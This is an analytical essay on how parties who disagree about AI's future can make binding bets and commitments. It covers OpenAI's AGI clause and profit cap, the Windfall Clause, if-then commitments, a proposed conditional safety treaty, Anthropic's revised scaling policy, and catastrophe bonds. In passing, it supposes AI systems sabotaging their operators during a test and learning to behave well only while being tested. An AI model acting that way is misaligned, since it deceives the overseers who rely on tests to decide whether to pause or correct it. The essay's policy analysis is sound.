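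The cap is better evidence than the AGI clause that the two companies had different expectations. OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and employees. Kahn reports that the company considered AGI certain to be worth many times the cap. Hood wrote to Nadella in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI was describing what would happen if it built AGI, though, so its claims do not strictly conflict with Hood's.

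A cap can be expensive even when success is unlikely. An investor who sees a 1% chance of a 1,000-fold return gives up 900 times the stake if that return occurs, or nine times the stake on average. Hood's lack of concern makes sense only if she thought such returns were much less likely than that, or did not consider them.

Microsoft was not among the first investors, and OpenAI did not disclose Microsoft's cap. According to GeekWire, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times the amount invested. The $92 billion was apparently the cap, and under a footnote it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double in four years. If the profit test for AGI was tied to what investors were owed, as The Information's wording suggests, this increase would also have raised the profit required to meet the contract's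 definition of AGI.

The online post *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* cites a 2023 report in The Economist that a rule change would raise the 100-fold cap on the first investors' returns. It also estimates that those investors would have reached the original cap when OpenAI's value hit $300 billion, if the company had been worth $3 billion or less in 2019.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would abandon the capped structure, and the October 2025 deal removed Microsoft's caps. By then, Microsoft's $135 billion stake was worth more than the $92 billion in the memo. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion and Microsoft still held 27%, its stake would be worth $2.7 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have been capped at about $570 billion, even after ten annual increases of 20%.

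### The Charter's pledge to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its own investors received less or nothing.

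The Charter's trigger is a probability, so the parties can disagree about whether it has been met, which is the kind of disagreement a contract is supposed to get around. OpenAI might think a rival had a 30% chance of success while the rival put it at 70%, and the Charter does not specify whose estimate counts. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival shared its values. A company that expects to lead will think the trigger is unlikely to be met, and if it falls behind, it can conclude that the leader is not careful enough to deserve help.

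Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an argument that the pledge already obliges OpenAI to assist Anthropic, a rival developer that strongly emphasises safety. Anthropic paid nothing for the pledge and signed no agreement, so it would have little basis for enforcing it. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the pledge, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside.

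### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract that would bind an AI developer to donate part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. The money would go towards the common good, for example by supporting people who had lost their jobs to AI. The suggested donation rates work like income tax bands, with each rate applying only to the profits within its band.

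| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in that band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Profits above 1% of world output count as a windfall. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and the researchers found no company in history that had reached 1%. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe about a tenth of them.

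In the main example in *The Windfall Clause*, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which comes to about $488 billion a year. An earlier paper with the same title (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) estimated what it would cost a company to promise these payments in 2019. It assumed a 1% chance of reaching such profits, a payment of $488 billion every year from then on, and a discount rate of about 10% a year. The expected cost was $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

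With a discount rate of exactly 10% and payments starting in 2060, the same assumptions give about $1.1 billion. The result depends heavily on how likely and how distant the windfall is:

| Chance of a windfall | First payment in 41 years | First payment in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.1 billion | $21 billion |
| 20% | $22 billion | $414 billion |

The legal case for the clause depends on its low expected cost. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to act in the company's interests, and courts expect its donations to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion. Directors who expected a windfall within ten years would have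 a much harder time making this argument, so a company has to sign early.

Even companies that don't doubt the windfall may have a reason to sign early. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which developers can move faster by taking fewer precautions. A promise to share the prize makes winning less valuable, so each developer has less reason to cut corners. While no company is clearly ahead, some versions of the clause can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every company better off on average. Companies that agree completely about the future could sign such a deal, because none of them knows who will win.

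### Whether a cheap promise is easy to drop

A commenter on *FHI Report*, a forum post about the Windfall Clause, objected that a company might sign it while the expected cost is low, then find its incentives badly distorted when the cost becomes large. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying, or break their promise outright.

OpenAI's record partly supports the objection, since the AGI clause, the profit cap and the Charter's pledge all lost their force before they required a major sacrifice. But J&J came to treat its earn-out as worthless, and a court still made it pay. Auris's former shareholders had already sold their company and had no reason to release J&J.

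| Promise | Who could insist on it | What that party wanted from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| J&J's earn-out | Auris's former shareholders | Only the money |
| AGI clause | OpenAI | Consent to its restructuring, and freedom to use other clouds |
| Cap on returns | OpenAI's non-profit | Further investment in the company it controlled |
| Charter's pledge | Nobody outside OpenAI | – |
| Windfall Clause | The body that distributes the donations | Possibly nothing until a windfall arrives |

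A promise is therefore easy to drop if nobody can enforce it, or if the party that can enforce it needs something else from the party that made it. Doubt that the trigger will ever occur probably makes this worse, because people put less effort into drafting terms they never expect to use. Auris and J&J both gave the largest milestone a high chance of success, and Auris negotiated detailed protections for it. OpenAI left the specifics of the Charter's pledge for later.

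The low cost of signing also affects who signs, and the most willing companies may be the ones that will never owe anything. A company that privately expects a windfall within ten years faces something like the $414 billion in the table, while a company with no real prospect of one can sign for almost nothing and get good publicity.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company make small payments once its profits pass 0.1% of world output, partly because having paid would make it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. They also consider giving a non-profit bonds that convert into shares if a windfall arrives, so that it would hold an asset from the start. OpenAI's non-profit had a claim of that kind, to all returns above the investors' caps, and gave it up in 2025 to become a minority shareholder.

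## If-then commitments and the proposed conditional AI safety treaty

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safety measures, or to pause, if an AI system reaches a stated capability. It takes effect earlier than the Windfall Clause, which would share out money after AI had succeeded. Several AI companies have published such commitments, and researchers have proposed a treaty on the same principle. Both resemble the contract between the two states, except that nobody pays the sceptic up front.

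### A compromise between different forecasts

Holden Karnofsky, who made the bet on economic upheaval with Caplan, argued for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In his main example, about weapons of mass destruction, he imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. An AI model crosses what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

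The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both must not release or keep the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development once tests show that a model is close to being able to give such advice.

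Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments could be "an appealing compromise" between people who expect the triggering capability very soon and people who expect it in the distant future or never. The first group can expect real safeguards, while the second can expect to pay for little more than testing. He made a similar argument in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*.

The argument assumes that both sides agree on what to do if the capability arrives. Karnofsky writes that people need not agree on whether the risks are imminent, only that certain situations would call for certain safeguards. In his example, he also assumes that the commitment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Few people would dispute these assumptions for AI that coaches terrorists, but there is far less agreement about AI that might escape human control, the proposed treaty's main concern.

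### What the treaty would ask of a sceptic

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, introduced its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2024 essay for TIME. The essay acknowledges that many people find an immediate global pause unpalatable because AGI may still be a long way off. It quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Someone with that view would seem to give up little by supporting the treaty, because countries would halt unsafe training only when AI came too close to escaping human control, and all the AI of 2024 was far below that level.

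*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the provisions. Oversight would begin when a developer trained a model using more than a certain amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The paper does not name a figure, but the proposals it reviews start regulating anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it as better algorithms achieved more with each operation.

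| Duty | Who carries it out | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during training, with access to the model's inner workings | AI safety institutes or other public bodies | Every model above the compute threshold |
| Audits of security and management | Accredited private auditors | Every developer of such models |
| Reports on customers' use of compute | Cloud companies | All the time |
| Chip tracking, remote monitoring and inspections | States, perhaps with an international body | All the time |
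| Pause in development | States | After the institutes judge a model's risk unacceptable |

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

Of the items in the table, only the pause depends on a disputed event. If everything else cost a sceptical state 10, and it saw a 5% chance of a pause costing 100, its expected cost would be 15, rather than the 5 it would expect from the pause alone. The state would bear the 10 however unlikely it thought a pause was. Scholefield and colleagues therefore look for ways to reward countries for joining, and think access to trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising.

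The compute threshold is easy to define and fairly easy to monitor, but it would make a poor trigger for the pause. Developers intend to train larger models, so the sceptic and the worried party would expect any given threshold to be crossed at about the same time. The treaty instead makes the pause depend on an expert verdict on risk, which people disagree about.

That verdict raises the problem of who has to prove what. Under the treaty, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while states must pause a model if the institutes determine that it does. A model that leaves the institutes unsure fails the first standard but does not trigger the pause. Scholefield and colleagues describe researchers as split over the same problem. Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade any policymaker of the danger, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps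 non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety.

In the *TIME* version, a developer could keep building more general AI if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002%. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics ended with a median forecast of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.0016% a year, so a typical sceptic might think that all AI together already meets the limit. But this would be hard to prove. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer relying on a clean record alone would therefore need about 150,000 years of operation, or 150,000 independent copies running safely for a year. Even a sceptic who is sure that AI is safe could expect frequent pauses,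 because a regulator might demand proof that nobody can give.

Scholefield and colleagues also note that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The worried state would then rely on the sceptic's institute to declare that the sceptic must pause.

### Doubting the capability and doubting the harm

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and still react to the treaty in opposite ways. A survey question about catastrophe alone would not distinguish them. One thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will reach the dangerous capability, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does. The other is 95% sure that AI will reach it, but puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at only about 0.1%.

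Suppose a signatory loses 100 if there is a pause and gains 15 from signing, the same amount as the price in the two-state example. The person who doubts the capability expects to lose 0.05 × 100 = 5, so they sign. The person who doubts the harm expects to lose 0.95 × 100 = 95 to prevent something they think is almost impossible, so they refuse.

A worried party could persuade the second person by offering more than 95, but that would be an ordinary purchase, since the two agree about how likely the trigger is. They might do better to change the trigger. The sceptic could promise to pause when a test shows that a capable system is dangerous, for example if it sabotages its operators during the test, rather than when AI becomes capable.

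Suppose the worried party is also 95% sure that the capability will arrive. It thinks half of the systems with that capability would be dangerous, that a test would expose half of the dangerous ones in time, and that stopping a dangerous system is worth 300. Someone who doubts that the capability will arrive might accept those odds if it did. Someone who doubts the harm might put the chance that a test would ever show danger at 1%.

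| | Pause when the capability arrives | Pause when a test shows danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to someone who doubts the capability | 5 | 1.25 |
| Expected cost to someone who doubts the harm | 95 | 0.95 |
| Expected worth to the worried party | 142.5 | 71 |

If the trigger is a test of danger, either sceptic would sign for 15. But the worried party gets half as much protection, and even less if systems learn to behave well during tests. The graded safety measures discussed earlier have the same weakness.

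A sceptic also loses less under a treaty than under a unilateral promise. If 60 of the 100 lost by pausing came from falling behind rivals who kept training, a pause that bound everyone would reduce the loss to 40. The sceptic would then expect to lose 38, which is still more than the 15 on offer.

### Which sceptics are left

When Karnofsky wrote his primer in 2024, he thought even the best models were probably not close to the weapons tripwire. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said the company would "maintain or improve" its protections against that kind of misuse. People who had expected safeguards soon were right about at least one company.

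AI research has also sped up. In November 2026 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the findings had moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

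People can still doubt more distant capabilities. Anthropic said in November that its newest model did not seem close to replacing all its research staff, and Lorica notes that we can learn little from METR's evidence about complex work without clear answers. But someone who gave AI-accelerated research a 5% chance in 2024 would struggle to defend that estimate now.

Doubts about harm last longer, because passing every test of ability does not show that people will lose control of a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold for accelerated research. A sceptic could fairly cite this as a case in which a capability trigger would have required a pause when there was little danger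 to prevent.

The remaining sceptics are therefore probably more often people who doubt that these capabilities would cause harm, and Karnofsky's compromise offers them less. Drafters could restore its appeal by choosing a trigger that some people still doubt AI will reach, such as the complete replacement of human researchers. The more advanced the trigger, though, the less time there is to act if the worried side is right.

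A pause also becomes more expensive as the capability gets closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Halting that research once it worked would cost far more than halting it beforehand, just as Microsoft's growing dependence on OpenAI made the AGI clause more costly. If the pause would cost 1,000 by the time it was due, even a sceptic who gave the trigger a 5% chance would face an expected cost of 50.

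### Anthropic's retreat from pausing alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old policy, the company would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a further reason for the change. Reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said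 it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Critics replied that the company had led people to expect more. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, and another pointed out that Karnofsky himself had written the paper on if-then commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust. Yudkowsky, in a comment reproduced with that essay, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

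Karnofsky's 2024 primer had recommended an escape clause for early voluntary commitments that would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models. It also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The critics' complaint is still reasonable, because a worried party can rely very little on a promise that the other party can rewrite.

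Anthropic's new commitments depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model above the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes no firm promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. A worried party would most want a pause in that situation, and a treaty binding every leading developer would be one way to get it.

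### When the trigger is a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which requires Anthropic to judge that:

- it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help;
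- automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continues, is likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

Anthropic can measure how fast its models have improved, but it has to estimate how fast they would have improved without AI, what caused the difference and what will happen next. It revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace level. Anthropic's reason is sensible, because a level pace need not lead to further acceleration. In a contract,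 however, the other party would want a say before the party bound by the trigger redefined it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the threshold through three versions of Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus that an American company files before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier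 one covered only that model, while the announcement was about where the research is heading.

METR had spent 11 weeks studying the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its main figures, which come from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that tracks general AI capability. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Whether the pace had doubled depended on the choice of measure:

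| Measure of acceleration | Estimate | At least double? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate from AECI | 1.9 | Just short |
| Low end of its 95% interval | 1.5 | No |
| High end of its 95% interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 | No |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | Just short |
| Anthropic's expectation in November | Not published | Yes |

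Informed people also reached different verdicts. Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had now crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

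Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its own determination on.

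If a contract's trigger is an expectation, the parties have to argue about the future as soon as they sign, instead of letting events settle the disagreement. Suppose the worried party expects an acceleration of 2.5 next year and the sceptic expects 1.3, both within the range that METR would not find surprising. The sceptic must pause at once, at a cost of 100, if the worried party's forecast counts, but owes nothing if its own does. A sceptic who signed expecting a cost of 5 will insist on its own forecast, and the worried party will then have to wait for the evidence anyway.

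There is still a good reason to act on forecasts. Benchmarks lag behind research, so by the time they show faster progress, the work that caused it is over and the next models may be well advanced. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. A contract could require a pause when measured acceleration reached 1.5, instead of when someone expected it to reach 2. The sceptic might then give the trigger a 15% chance instead of 5%, and would want more in return. But the sceptic could put a price on that risk, which it cannot do for the other side's future opinions. The contract would also have to name the index, the models and the analyst, since METR's central estimate of 1.9 would trigger the pause and its estimate of 1.4 would not.

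Anthropic made its determination under a policy that no longer requires it to pause alone. Meeting the threshold requires ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports. Nobody can tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if that conclusion had required it to stop work, but GovAI's account of the old policy gives some reason to doubt it. METR (2026) had also found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

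If a developer decides whether its own trigger has been met, mild consequences make it easier for the developer to be candid but give the worried party less protection. The proposed treaty keeps the severe consequence and has public institutes decide instead. The institutes would need the kind of material that Anthropic would not let METR publish, and a developer's government might be just as unwilling to show it to a rival. The worried state could then have to accept a finding that the trigger has not yet been met without seeing the forecasts behind it.

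## Insurance and catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

Someone who promises to pay after a disaster may later be unable or unwilling to do so. A catastrophe bond removes that risk because investors put up the full payout in advance. Governments and insurers use these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and some researchers want AI developers to use them too.

### How a catastrophe bond works

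The World Bank sold a fairly typical catastrophe bond for Jamaica in May 2026, described in its *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond*. Investors paid $200 million for four-year bonds that earn ordinary interest plus a margin of 6.75% a year. The margin, $13.5 million a year, is the price of the cover. If a storm is strong enough to meet the trigger, which depends on the air pressure at its centre, investors lose between 30% and 100% of their $200 million, and Jamaica receives what they lose. Otherwise, they get the full amount back.

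The modelling firm Moody's RMS estimated the average annual loss on Jamaica's $200 million catastrophe bond at 2.48%, or about $5 million, so the cover costs 2.7 times its expected payout. Jamaica can still gain, as a homeowner does from fire insurance, because money matters far more to it after a hurricane. Its previous cover paid out $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, according to NCB Capital Markets' *World Bank Prices US$200.0Mn Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*.

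Disagreement can provide a second reason to trade. Suppose a government fears an AI-driven cyberattack on its power grid and sponsors a one-year, $100 million bond that pays it the full amount if such an attack happens. The government puts the chance at 15%, the investors put it at 2%, and they agree on a margin of 8%. The investors receive $8 million and expect to lose $2 million, so they expect to gain $6 million. The government pays $8 million and expects to receive $15 million, so it expects to gain $7 million.

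Suppose a catastrophe bond would pay the government $100 million after an attack. If a dollar is worth the same to the government before and after the attack, the bond is a pure bet. But if a dollar after the attack is worth three dollars before it, the government and the investors could trade even if they agreed on the chance of an attack. If both put it at 5%, the government would pay up to $15 million for the coverage, and the investors would want a little over $5 million.

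The margin also gives outsiders some idea of what investors believe. If investors care only about average returns, a margin of 8% means that buyers thought the expected loss was below 8%. It does not show how far below, because investors usually want extra return for taking a risk. Worried investors don't buy, so the price mostly reflects the views of the least worried people with money to invest.

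### What happened to the World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are a better test case for AI catastrophe bonds than hurricane bonds are, because pandemic risk was hard to model and people had to argue about what should count as a disaster. Hurricanes have a long record and a trigger that instruments can measure.

The World Bank (2017) launched pandemic bonds and similar contracts called swaps to raise money for poor countries during an outbreak. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, had seen how slowly donors responded to Ebola in West Africa in 2014. He promised that in future a lot of money would go out "with the first case", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). Investors wanted far more of the bonds than the Bank was selling.

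| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Diseases | Flu, coronavirus | Coronavirus, Ebola and related viruses, three other fevers |
| Modelled average loss | 3.57% a year | 7.74% a year |
| Price of cover | 6.9% a year | 11.5% a year |
| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

The modelled losses and prices come from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a directory of catastrophe bonds. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout:

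- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases;
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

China reported the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. The first calculation, in early April, showed that the growth condition had not been met. Artemis thought this might be because China counted as an eligible country and its cases were falling. A second calculation, reported on 17 April, showed that growth had turned positive on 31 March. Investors lost all of Class B and a sixth of Class A, a total of $195.84 million. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries, and the last of it arrived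 by the end of September.

In late February, buyers were bidding around 50 cents on the dollar for Class B bonds, and by 2 March some price sheets showed bids as low as 5 cents. A bid of 5 cents suggests buyers thought a total loss was about 95% likely, more than six weeks before anyone confirmed it. But prices can also overshoot, as when some bids for Class A fell to 75 cents even though a coronavirus could not cost its holders more than 17 cents.

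Critics complained most about the delay. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cited World Health Organization estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak would have cost $5 million in the first month and $490 million four months later. The bonds also paid nothing for the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. About 1,700 people had died there by July 2019, but too few had died in neighbouring Uganda to meet the cross-border condition. The economist Lawrence Summers called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake" (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *The devil's in the detail*). The facility did send $61.4 million to fight Ebola in Congo, but from a separate cash fund that did not depend on the bonds.

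The strict conditions were partly meant to attract investors. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, argued that the designers had to make a payout less likely so that the bonds would sell. Each extra condition reassures a sceptical investor but removes some of the protection the worried side is paying for.

The other main complaint was the cost. Donors paid $107.2 million over three years, while the modelled losses imply an average payout of about $64 million over that period. Donors could expect to gain only if they thought payouts would be about two-thirds higher than the model implied. They got back almost twice what they paid, but the Center for Global Development argued that this no more made the insurance a good buy than winning a lottery makes the ticket one. It also argued that the World Bank did not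 need the insurance, because its yearly lending routinely rose or fell by more than the whole sum insured. The Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

### Insurers are backing away from AI

Ordinary liability insurance would be a simpler way to cover AI disasters, but insurers have become less willing to offer it. In November 2025, PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* cited a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. WR Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

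In 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers copy, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers file to use the exclusions, though nobody yet knew how many would use them. In September most policies still did not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

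AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic warned in its October share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

These exclusions are only weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe, because insurers also dislike losses that arrive together. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the customers rely on the same AI model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims that year and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average is still 100 a year, but 10,000 claims at once could bankrupt the insurer.

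While some insurers are retreating from AI risks, several start-ups are competing to price or insure them, according to a LawAI blog post whose author works for one of the firms. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh has also warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

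### Pricing disasters that have never happened

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can yet list the possible disasters, let alone estimate their probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise regularly.

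The precedent is terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers use these details to work out which buildings and workers would be affected.

The basic model treats total losses as a random number of events of random size, so the average yearly loss is the average number of events multiplied by their average cost. Suppose AI accidents have happened twice a year and cost $50 million each, an average of $100 million a year. A scenario team then describes an attack on the power grid, which underwriters estimate has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion. That adds $200 million and brings the average yearly loss to $300 million, so an insurer that looked only at past accidents would have missed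 two-thirds of it.

Carpenter and colleagues think the process could also reduce excessive fear, since a frightening idea may look less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen and what might stop it. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which is sensible because people who invent a vivid disaster may come to find it too believable.

However, the terrorism exercise covers only the easier half of the task, which is estimating losses. Insurers assume that the bomb goes off, so they don't have to estimate how likely that is. Two competent underwriters could agree on the cost of an attack on the grid and still differ a hundredfold on its probability.

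### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Proposals for covering large AI disasters differ in how they deal with that disagreement.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | Whose estimate sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bonds | Developers pay investors, who may lose their money | Developers every year, investors after a disaster | The investors' |
| Compulsory insurance with government backing | Developers pay premiums, and insurers and then taxpayers cover damage | Developers every year, the others after a disaster | Insurers' up to a limit, and the government's above it |
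| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer or its insurer | After a smaller accident | A court's |
| "Apocalypse insurance" | Developers pay everyone they put at risk | Before any harm | One that everyone accepts, or an authority's |

In the magazine article *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds against specified AI disasters. Weil is a law professor, and Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

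Reti and Weil guess that investors in AI catastrophe bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a return of 10% to 14%. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The assumed return is five to seven times the expected loss, compared with 2.7 times for Jamaica's bond and 1.5 to 1.9 times for the pandemic bonds. Because this multiple varies so much, the price of an AI bond would be hard to interpret. If investors wanted a 12% return, they might expect to lose 1.7% a year and want seven times that, or expect to lose 8% and want 1.5 times that. Reti and Weil suggest that a failure to sell the bonds would show that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also stay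 away because the trigger was vague, or because an AI disaster would also lower the value of their technology shares.

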